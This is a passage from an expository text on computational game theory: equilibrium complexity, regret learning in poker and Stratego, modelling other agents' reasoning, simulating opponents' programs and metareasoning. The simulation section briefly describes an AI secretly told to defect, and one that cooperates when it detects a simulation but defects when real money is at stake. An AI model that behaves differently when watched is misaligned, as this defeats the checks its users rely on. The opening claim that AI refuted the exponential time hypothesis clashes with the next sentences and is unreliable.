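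Deligkas and colleagues also showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, achieving near-best welfare takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps for values of $\varepsilon$ up to nearly one-eighth. AI models have refuted that hypothesis, so the bound no longer follows. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a similar bound, proved by Aviad Rubinstein, on finding any approximate equilibrium for small fixed $\varepsilon$. That bound no longer follows either, at least if its assumption is as strong as Deligkas and colleagues take it to be. But the new 3-SAT algorithm only slightly reduces the exponent, and slightly weaker assumptions would give almost the same bounds. The PPAD-completeness and NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis.

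### Traffic lights

Players can sometimes do better with a shared signal. In Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's example, two drivers approach a junction from different streets:

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Driver 1 goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a traffic light shows green to one of two drivers, chosen at random, and red to the other. The driver with the green light gets 5 by going and would get 4 by stopping. The driver with the red light gets 1 by stopping and would get 0 by going. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys, so this is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each driver expects 3 on average, compared with 2.5 if each tosses a separate coin to decide.

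If the light shows red to both drivers a third of the time, the average payoff rises further, to 3.33 each. A driver who sees red then can't tell what the other sees and expects 2.5 from either action, so still has no reason to disobey.

The agent can find this best correlated equilibrium by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four cells, and each condition that a player can't gain by disobeying a recommendation is a linear inequality. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so each cell's probability is a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer linear.

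When a game is described compactly, the agent can't list a probability for every cell because there are too many. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method that finds some correlated equilibrium in many such games, including graphical games and games in which players choose among roads that can become congested. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) gives a version that computes an equilibrium exactly. But finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in most of these classes of games. The exceptions include games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters.

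Equilibria are harder to compute in game trees because a strategy has to cover every situation the player could face. A player with 30 decision points and two actions at each has more than a billion strategies. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, November 2026) proves that finding a correlated equilibrium of a game tree, where a signal gives each player a whole strategy before play begins, is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem is PPAD-complete if the signal may use only a limited number of strategy combinations. Without that limit, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists.

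Deciding whether such an equilibrium exceeds a given level of welfare is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method whether or not P equals NP. If the signal instead recommends one move at a time, polynomial-time methods can find an equilibrium.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in some games where players choose from a continuous range of strategies. The usual view that correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria therefore holds for games written as payoff tables and for many compact games, but not for every kind of game.

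### Teams that can't share what they see

Planning can be even harder for agents that share the same goal. Suppose two robots are searching different floors of a building without a radio link. At each step, each robot takes one of two actions and then makes one of two observations. A policy must give a robot an action for every sequence of observations it might make, including the empty sequence before its first action. Over five steps there are 31 such sequences, so each robot has $2^{31}$ policies and the team has $2^{62}$ pairs of policies, or nearly five billion billion. Over ten steps there are about $10^{616}$ pairs. The robots can't plan separately, because the best action for one depends on how the other will respond to observations the first can't see.

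Researchers call this a decentralised POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with a finite horizon. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time method exists for this problem.

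Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for some goal-seeking teams whose members' movements and observations don't affect one another. It also shows that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class it covers. Robots that could share everything instantly without using any resources could plan as a single agent, but if messages use resources, the team also has to plan when to send them.

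### Learning an equilibrium by regret

In practice, programs often approach an equilibrium by playing against themselves and correcting their mistakes. A simple form of this method, regret minimisation, works as follows:

1. Each player chooses an action at random, using its current probabilities.
2. For every action, the player calculates how much more it would have earned by taking that action, and adds the difference to a running total, the action's regret.
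3. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative totals.
4. After many rounds, the player averages the strategies it has used.

Suppose the robot and the thief both start by choosing each route half the time. The robot expects to lose 1 parcel. If it had always taken the side street, it would have expected to lose only 0.5, so that route has a regret of 0.5, and the robot takes it in the next round. The thief would have done better in the courtyard, so he goes there and catches nothing. Their strategies keep swinging, but the averages approach the equilibrium, in which both choose the courtyard a quarter of the time.

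This convergence to a Nash equilibrium holds for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, play approaches coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action instead of following the signal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that people often mistake these for correlated equilibria, which meet a stricter condition. Coarse correlated equilibria may also have low welfare. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) shows that finding one with even a small fixed share of the best welfare is NP-hard if the equilibrium can mix only a limited number of strategy pairs, as it does after a short period of learning.

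### From poker to Stratego

Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this method at every decision point in a game tree. Programs based on it beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and at a multiplayer version in 2019. Poker is a fairly convenient game for such programs, because a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. Newer programs have won at games with far more hidden information:

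| Game | What a player can't see | Result against top humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess | Enemy pieces on squares the player can't move to | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Stratego | The types of the opponent's 40 pieces | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Generals.io | Parts of the map | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays chess with imperfect information. Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and builds a game tree from a sample of a few hundred. It approximates an equilibrium by regret minimisation, extends the tree and repeats until time runs out. It leaves out positions that it treats as irrelevant. This shortcut is not always sound in theory, but it worked well enough for Obscuro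 to beat the top-ranked player on ordinary consumer hardware.

Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces, but training Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, and a second network learned to predict the hidden pieces. Its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while the program couldn't adapt to him. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that took seven days to train on four graphics processors.

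These results are consistent with the hardness proofs. All three contests are zero-sum, so PPAD-completeness doesn't apply to them, and a program can beat the best humans without finding an exact equilibrium. Ataraxos provides stronger evidence that typical cases can be manageable, because it also set a new record at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and planning for teams whose members have different information is NEXP-complete in general.

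But all these games have fixed rules and known payoffs, and a program can practise them almost without limit. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run more than 40 million frames a second on one processor, while the delivery robot meets its rival once a day. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work where designers can build fast, accurate simulators, but nobody has such a simulator for a rival company's plans. The robot doesn't know the rival's payoffs either. Suppose the rival has a customer on the side street who makes that route worth 5 minutes to it instead of 2. The rival will then take the side street every day, and of the equilibria the robot calculated from the original table, only the one in which the robot takes the courtyard will still be correct.

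### Getting others to play along

Even if the robot knows all the payoffs and has found the best equilibrium, the other players may not play their part in it. Suppose two robots from different companies can lift a heavy crate together, which is worth 4 to each. Either can instead deliver small parcels alone, which is worth 3. A robot that goes to the crate and finds nobody there gets nothing.

It is an equilibrium for both robots to go to the crate, which gives the highest total, but also for both to deliver parcels. A robot should go to the crate only if the chance that the other will come is above three-quarters. According to Garrido-Merchán, agents that learn independently, with some randomness in their choices, tend to settle on the safer equilibrium instead of the better one.

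A central controller could send both robots to the crate. Separate robots, like the two at the depot, need some way to coordinate even if they have the same values. A traffic light works only because drivers can see it, know what it means and expect others to obey it. Without such a signal, each robot has to predict what the other expects it to do.

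## Predicting other agents by reproducing their reasoning

In an equilibrium, all players predict one another correctly. An agent facing a particular rival can instead work out how that rival is likely to decide, even if the rival decides badly, and choose the best response.

### Guessing how far others think

In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick more than 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 45, and so on down to zero, which is the only equilibrium. But *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, so a player who picks zero will usually lose.

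Level-k reasoning explains these guesses by assuming that people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. Thinking further can make a player's prediction worse. A level-10 player assumes that everyone else is at level 9 and picks 0.9, which loses because the others stopped much earlier.

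Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model avoids this. It assumes that the share of players who think $k$ steps ahead is

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. A $k$-step thinker knows the relative shares of all the players who think fewer steps, but wrongly believes that nobody else thinks as far as $k$ steps. With $\tau=1.5$, a two-step thinker expects 40 per cent of the others to pick at random and 60 per cent to pick 33.3. That gives an average of 40, so the two-step thinker picks 26.7.

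| Steps | Share of players | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Guess in level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, average 50 | Random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

The average guess of this whole population is 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. When the Danish newspaper Politiken ran the game in 2005, the 19,196 participants guessed about 33 on average.

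Camerer and colleagues found that values of $\tau$ between 1 and 2 fitted the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest using 1.5 for new ones. In this sense, people reason an average of about 1.5 levels deep. A person who picks 27 may be unable to think further or may expect others not to, so the figure doesn't measure ability. An agent that plays only once doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But if the same group plays repeatedly, the average choice moves close to zero, and a prediction based on first attempts soon becomes inaccurate.

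In some games, people who think only a few steps ahead still end up close to an equilibrium. Suppose the delivery robot's rival at the depot comes from a population with $\tau=1.5$. A zero-step thinker picks a route at random. A one-step thinker takes the side street, because the courtyard is worth only 1 minute on average against a random opponent. A two-step thinker expects many rivals to take the side street and so takes the courtyard. Anyone who thinks further expects too many two-step thinkers in the courtyard and takes the side street. In total, 36 per cent take the courtyard, close to the one-third in the equilibrium where both robots choose at random. Camerer and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why people deciding whether to enter a small market come close to equilibrium at the first attempt.

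The model is less accurate when only two people play the guessing game. The lower number then always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the other person does. With $\tau=1.5$, the model predicts that 78 per cent of people will pick zero, but Camerer and colleagues found that far fewer did.

### Putting the other agent's beliefs into the state

The guessing game ends after one move, but when agents act repeatedly and can't see everything, a rival's next action depends on what it has observed and concluded so far. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to cover such cases. In its interactive POMDP, the state consists of the physical situation and a model of the other agent. The model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can include the other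 agent's goals and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief as follows:

1. For each model of the other agent that it considers possible, it works out what an agent of that kind would have done.
2. It predicts how the two agents' actions together would have changed the physical situation.
3. It considers what the other agent might have observed, and updates the beliefs inside the model accordingly.
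4. It raises the probability of the combinations that fit its own observation.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with an example involving two doors. An agent gains 10 points if it opens the door hiding a prize and loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger. Each time it listens for the tiger, it loses 1 point and hears a growl that correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. An agent that hears two growls from the left can be 97 per cent sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door then gains it 6.7 points on average.

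Suppose a second agent is also playing, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The chance that it is on the left is only 85 per cent, and opening the right door has an expected payoff of −6.5. The first agent therefore has to predict whether the second agent opened a door. If the second agent started with no information, it would have been foolish to open a door in the first round, so the first growl is probably still valid evidence. A later growl is harder to rely on, because by then the second agent may have heard enough to open a door.

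If the beliefs in these models are nested without end, no program can compute the best action exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore set a fixed recursion depth, which is the number of layers of "I think that you think". At level 0, an agent treats everyone else's actions as random noise, so its decision problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent considers level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on.

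If an agent considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With 4 models, that is 256 POMDPs for 4 levels and 1,024 for 5. Each POMDP can be intractable by itself. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) adds that nesting also worsens the difficulties caused by the number of possible states and the number of possible histories.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent the agent's nested beliefs with a limited number of samples at each level. This makes the beliefs easier to update but doesn't reduce the number of policies the agent has to compare. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), one approximate method finds good plans for an agent interacting with four others when the problem has no special structure to exploit.

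An agent that reasons to a fixed depth can also misjudge a rival that reasons as deeply as it does. When Winfield's two robots sidestepped into each other's path, each was reasoning at level 1 and treating the other as level 0. Winfield notes that a robot could instead run its whole consequence engine from the other robot's position. If both did this, each might expect the other to move aside, and both might drive straight on.

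### How much depth is worth

Every extra level multiplies the computation, so a designer needs to know how much each one improves the results. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this with simulated agents in four competitive games, starting with rock-paper-scissors. The table shows what agents of different depths would do next if both players had just played paper. Psychologists call these depths orders of theory of mind.

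| Order | Expects the opponent to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper again | Scissors |
| 1 | Scissors, to beat the agent's paper | Rock |
| 2 | Rock, to beat the agent's scissors | Paper |
| 3 | Paper, to beat the agent's rock | Scissors |

An agent in the experiment could use a lower order than its highest in any round. It tracked how well each order had predicted the opponent and gave more weight to the orders that had done well. Each pair of agents played 20 rounds, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

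First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents in most conditions, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order agents. Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order agents, and whichever agent learned faster usually won.

The third-order agent's advantage may be small because rock-paper-scissors has only three actions. In the table, the third-order agent makes the same choice as the zero-order agent, so deeper reasoning soon stops producing new choices. De Weerd and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five actions, each of which beat exactly one other, but the advantage was still small. They found the same general pattern in a version where each action beat two others, and in a bidding game that required planning over five rounds.

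*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) also reports diminishing returns beyond the second order when agents trade with each other, a partly cooperative task. These results suggest that an agent with limited computing time should usually skip third-order reasoning and use the time for something else, such as learning faster or considering more models of its opponent, though they don't show that second-order reasoning is enough in every game.

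An agent that deals with people has another reason to stop early. *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* notes that people don't spontaneously use higher-order reasoning in strategic games, even when it would benefit them greatly. An agent that assumes they do may predict them less accurately than one with a simpler model of them.

### When correct prediction is impossible

Unlimited depth wouldn't guarantee good predictions either. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other from their actions, whatever learning method they use.

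Their example is a daily game of matching pennies. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The loser buys the winner a treat, such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and the type of treat depends on which sides the coins show. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose A becomes fairly sure that B will play tails. A's best response is to play tails for certain. If B predicts A well, she expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. For both predictions to be right, at least one player must choose at random. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her, since otherwise she would always take the better one.

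Foster and Young show that such a tie almost never occurs. Suppose the first ten days have led B to expect heads from A with a probability of 0.127. She is indifferent only if her tastes satisfy one exact equation containing that number. Only finitely many histories are possible after ten days, so she could have reached only finitely many predictions, each with its own equation. If her tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

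This argument assumes that the players care only about the current day. Foster and Young's full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games that are nearly zero-sum and in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all the actions. In these games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The published version states that predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, but does not specify the fraction.

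Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar pointed out that this condition is hard to meet. In matching pennies, A might believe that B's choices are like tosses of a biased coin and try to estimate the bias. But if B reasons in the same way about A, she will have a definite best response almost every day, so her choices won't be like coin tosses, and A will have given her actual strategy zero probability.

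The result matters less for the two robots at the depot, because their game has equilibria in which neither randomises and each can keep predicting the other correctly. The theorem also depends on players always taking the better option, however small its advantage. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that approximately rational players can predict well most of the time if they test their theories of each other and replace those that fail. Even when individual choices are unpredictable, an outside observer may find that their long-run frequencies are close to an equilibrium.

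### Predicting people from data

People aren't perfectly rational, so an agent may be able to predict them from records of what other people have done. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, did this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A neural network trained on human games predicted every player's moves from the board and the messages. A planning procedure then adjusted these predictions, assuming that players seek moves that benefit them but stay close to what people usually do. Cicero chose its own moves based on the adjusted predictions and wrote messages to fit its plan.

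In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice its human opponents' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. The human data mattered because Diplomacy has many equilibria. An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself did very well in a two-player version but badly in the seven-player version against opponents that had learned from human play.

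More recent systems are designed to predict people's choices in many tasks. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than the best specialised models from psychology in all but one of the experiments. On average it gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for the same language model without the extra training.

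This is an improvement, but it may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some of the experiments with an order always to give the same answer. Centaur still tended to predict the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the recorded choices and did not always use the task description. If an agent changes the rules and relies on such a model to predict how people will respond, its predictions could be wrong.

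Other researchers use language models to imitate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched the person's own 69 per cent of the time. When the people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as they were. That figure fell to 71 per cent when the model had only each person's demographic details. But the interviews brought no significant improvement over simpler descriptions in economic games, including the trust game, which are a more relevant test for an agent deciding whether to trust someone.

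Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got weaker results in 2025 with "digital twins" built from people's answers to about 500 questions. They compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's response and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which means the twins explained around 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the language model without any personal information. Surveys like Park's may make simulations look more accurate partly because they cover opinions and habits that people have already described in the interview.

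Language models can also misjudge how far people think ahead. Economists measure this with a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, a one-step thinker asks for 19, and so on. In the original experiment, most people asked for 17 or 18. When Yuan Gao and colleagues gave the game to language models in 2025, the models mostly asked for 19 or 20. The researchers tried several methods for making the models imitate people, but nearly all failed to reproduce the distribution of human answers.

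In the two-thirds game, the error went the other way. Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues found in 2025 that most language models picked lower numbers than people do, as if they expected more sophisticated opponents. Yet none of the models consistently picked zero in the two-player version, where it is always the best choice. These studies used now-outdated models, and newer ones may do better. But because the errors went in both directions, a designer can't correct such a model simply by assuming that it always thinks one step too many or too few.

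A model that can't tell one stranger from another may still be accurate about groups. That is enough for an agent that needs only a rough probability, like the agent with square-root values in the trust game. The agent should first check the model against real choices in the same kind of game, because a model that describes people's opinions well may still be wrong about what they do with money.

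### Paying to simulate a partner

If the other player is a program, an agent may be able to run it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this with a version of the trust game. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company share equally. If the company has secretly told the AI to defect, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice has to expect defection, so she keeps her money.

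Now suppose the company shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out in a simulation what the AI will do. She then invests only if it cooperates. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice keeps her money | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

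In the new equilibrium, Alice chooses at random whether to simulate the company, and the company chooses at random whether to cooperate. If the company knew that she would always simulate it, it would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by not simulating. But if she never simulated it, it would always defect.

Let $d$ be the chance that the AI defects. Alice is indifferent between investing blindly and simulating first when the average loss that simulation prevents equals its price:

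$$100d=7$$

so the AI defects 7 per cent of the time. The company gets 25 from cooperating. From defecting it gets 150 if Alice invests blindly and nothing if she checks. It is indifferent if she invests blindly one time in six, since $150/6=25$, and she simulates in the other five cases out of six. On average Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, while without simulation neither gains anything.

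If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that proportion depends only on the company's payoffs. But the AI now defects only 1 per cent of the time, which raises Alice's average gain to $23,750. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she does better to keep her money. At lower prices, there is still another equilibrium in which the company usually defects and Alice doesn't check, so making simulation available doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

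Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation that takes few enough resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, only the player who simulates can benefit. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people can start a business together, and one of them then protects her share of the profits with a password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both worse off. Kovařík and colleagues also showed that it is co-NP-hard in general to tell whether simulation would make both players better off.

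The method also requires Alice to test the same program she later deals with. The company could give her false code or change the program afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real situation, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect when real money is involved. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

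### When two programs run each other

In Alice's case, only one side could simulate the other. Suppose instead that two players each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. Each program can cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without access to the other's code, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

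Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate in an equilibrium, which he called a program equilibrium. His program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. But the two programs have to match character for character. If one has an extra space, both defect, even though they would otherwise behave the same way.

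A program can be more tolerant if it checks what its opponent does instead of how its opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program to see what move that program would make against it, then make the same move. But when two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program stop at random:

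1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy its action.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of stopping. The chain therefore contains 20 runs on average and has a less than 1 per cent chance of going beyond 100. The last program cooperates, the one that was simulating it copies this, and so on back to the real players. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them and chose different values of $\varepsilon$.

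A player who submits a program that always defects gets

$$0.05\times5+0.95\times1=1.2$$

on average, which is much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it would get only 1.04, but the chain would take 100 runs on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions these long running times as a drawback, and they matter most when each run involves a large neural network.

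Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, with the simulation taking the place of the last round. Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, although a selfish player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid cooperating in this case in episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). An agent that values both players' payoffs equally would have no reason to avoid it, because mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 and defecting gives a total of 5.

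Another approach is for a program to cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will. Researchers have shown that two such programs cooperate with each other and that no defector can exploit them. But it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*), while running the network is much simpler.

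Stopping at random works less well if each program has to run more than one simulation, as when a program in a three-player game simulates both of the others. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each run then starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow and the process may never end. A shared source of random numbers can prevent this by making all the programs at the same depth stop together. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can support a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's original method, but that without shared randomness it can't support every equilibrium that programs can reach by comparing code, as Tennenholtz's do.

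### Watching a simulation together

Two agents can watch the same simulation instead of running separate ones. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates both agents playing the prisoner's dilemma and shows them the result before they choose.

A single simulation isn't enough to get agents to cooperate. Agents that have just watched a simulation know that they are real, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. The simulated agents can work this out too, and since their choices won't change what the real agents do, they have no reason to cooperate either.

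Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too, as can the agents they simulate, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device rejects each request with a small probability, say 1 per cent. The agents in the innermost simulation then have to choose without a simulation to watch. The pair watching them chooses next, and each pair further out follows in turn, ending with the real agents, whose payoffs are the only ones that count.

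An agent that has watched a series of simulations now can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that someone else is watching. The chance that it is real is only 1 per cent. Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen someone defect. If an agent defects, it gains 2 points in the 1 per cent of cases where it is real. In the other 99 per cent, the agents watching it will defect, and so will everyone after them, which lowers its real counterpart's payoff from 3 to 1. The expected change is

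$$0.01\times2-0.99\times2=-1.96$$

so the agent cooperates.

Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. This makes cooperation possible between agents that will meet only once, but it brings back the problem of multiple equilibria. For example, both agents might always defect. Or one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other lets it defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by 10. Giving in may be the other agent's best response, so perfect simulation doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

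## Choosing well with limited computation

Running a simulation takes time, energy or money, and so does searching for an equilibrium or reasoning one level deeper about what other agents think. An agent that lacks the resources to work out the best action has to decide which computations are worth doing, and when to stop and act.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule in the late 1980s for deciding when to keep computing. A computation has no effect on the world by itself, so it is useful only if it might change what the agent does. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best.

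Suppose the agent estimates action A at 10 and action B at 9, and another simulation of B would cost 0.5. With probability 0.25 the simulation would raise the estimate for B to 13. Otherwise it would lower it, to about 7.7 if the present estimate of 9 is right on average. The agent would switch to B in the first case and gain 3. In the second it would take A, as it would have done anyway. The simulation is therefore worth

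$$0.25\times(13-10)-0.5=0.75-0.5=0.25$$

and the agent should run it. If the simulation could raise B to 9.9 at most, it would be worthless at any price, because the agent would choose A whatever the result. A simulation of A is useful for the opposite reason, since it might show that A is worth less than 9.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the rule to Othello. The program kept expanding its search tree wherever the estimated value of doing so was highest, and it soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) refined the method by valuing each possible reply separately. The new version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few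 to measure its playing strength, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

These programs valued each computation as if it were the last, which can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose a familiar route succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the agent knows nothing about a new route, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. One successful simulation would raise its estimate for the new route from 50 to 67 per cent, which isn't enough to change its choice, so the one-step rule gives the simulation no value. But a second success would raise the estimate to 75 per cent, and the agent would switch. The probability of two successes in a row is one third. If the agent stops at the first failure or after two successes, it runs 1.5 simulations on average and raises its expected success rate by $0.05/3\approx0.017$. It should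 start simulating if the computation for each one is worth less than a 0.011 increase in that rate.

Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible rule does too, so the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. They also proved that, for choices like this one, the agent should never run more than 18 simulations if each reduces utility by 0.01.

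Hay and colleagues also criticise UCT, the popular version of Monte Carlo tree search. Its selection formula comes from the theory of slot machines, where every pull of a bad lever loses money. Simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT too rarely re-examines actions that seem poor. It also has no rule for when to stop searching.

### Choosing what to compute

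An agent with limited computation has to choose which computations to run and when to stop. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging and finding nothing is worth 0.

| Site | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test | Accuracy of test |
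|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1/8 | 5 | 2 | 14/15 |
| B (silver) | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | Perfect |
| C (copper) | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | Perfect |

With 5 units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should spend the remaining time testing for gold rather than copper, which is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without any tests.

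With many actions, working out which one to test first is NP-hard, even if each action has only one simple test. An agent therefore can't always find the best way to use its computing time without using up that time. One answer is to leave this problem to the agent's designer. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a standard called bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program that the agent's hardware could run would do better overall in the agent's environment. Such a program may still handle some decisions badly.

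### Anytime search

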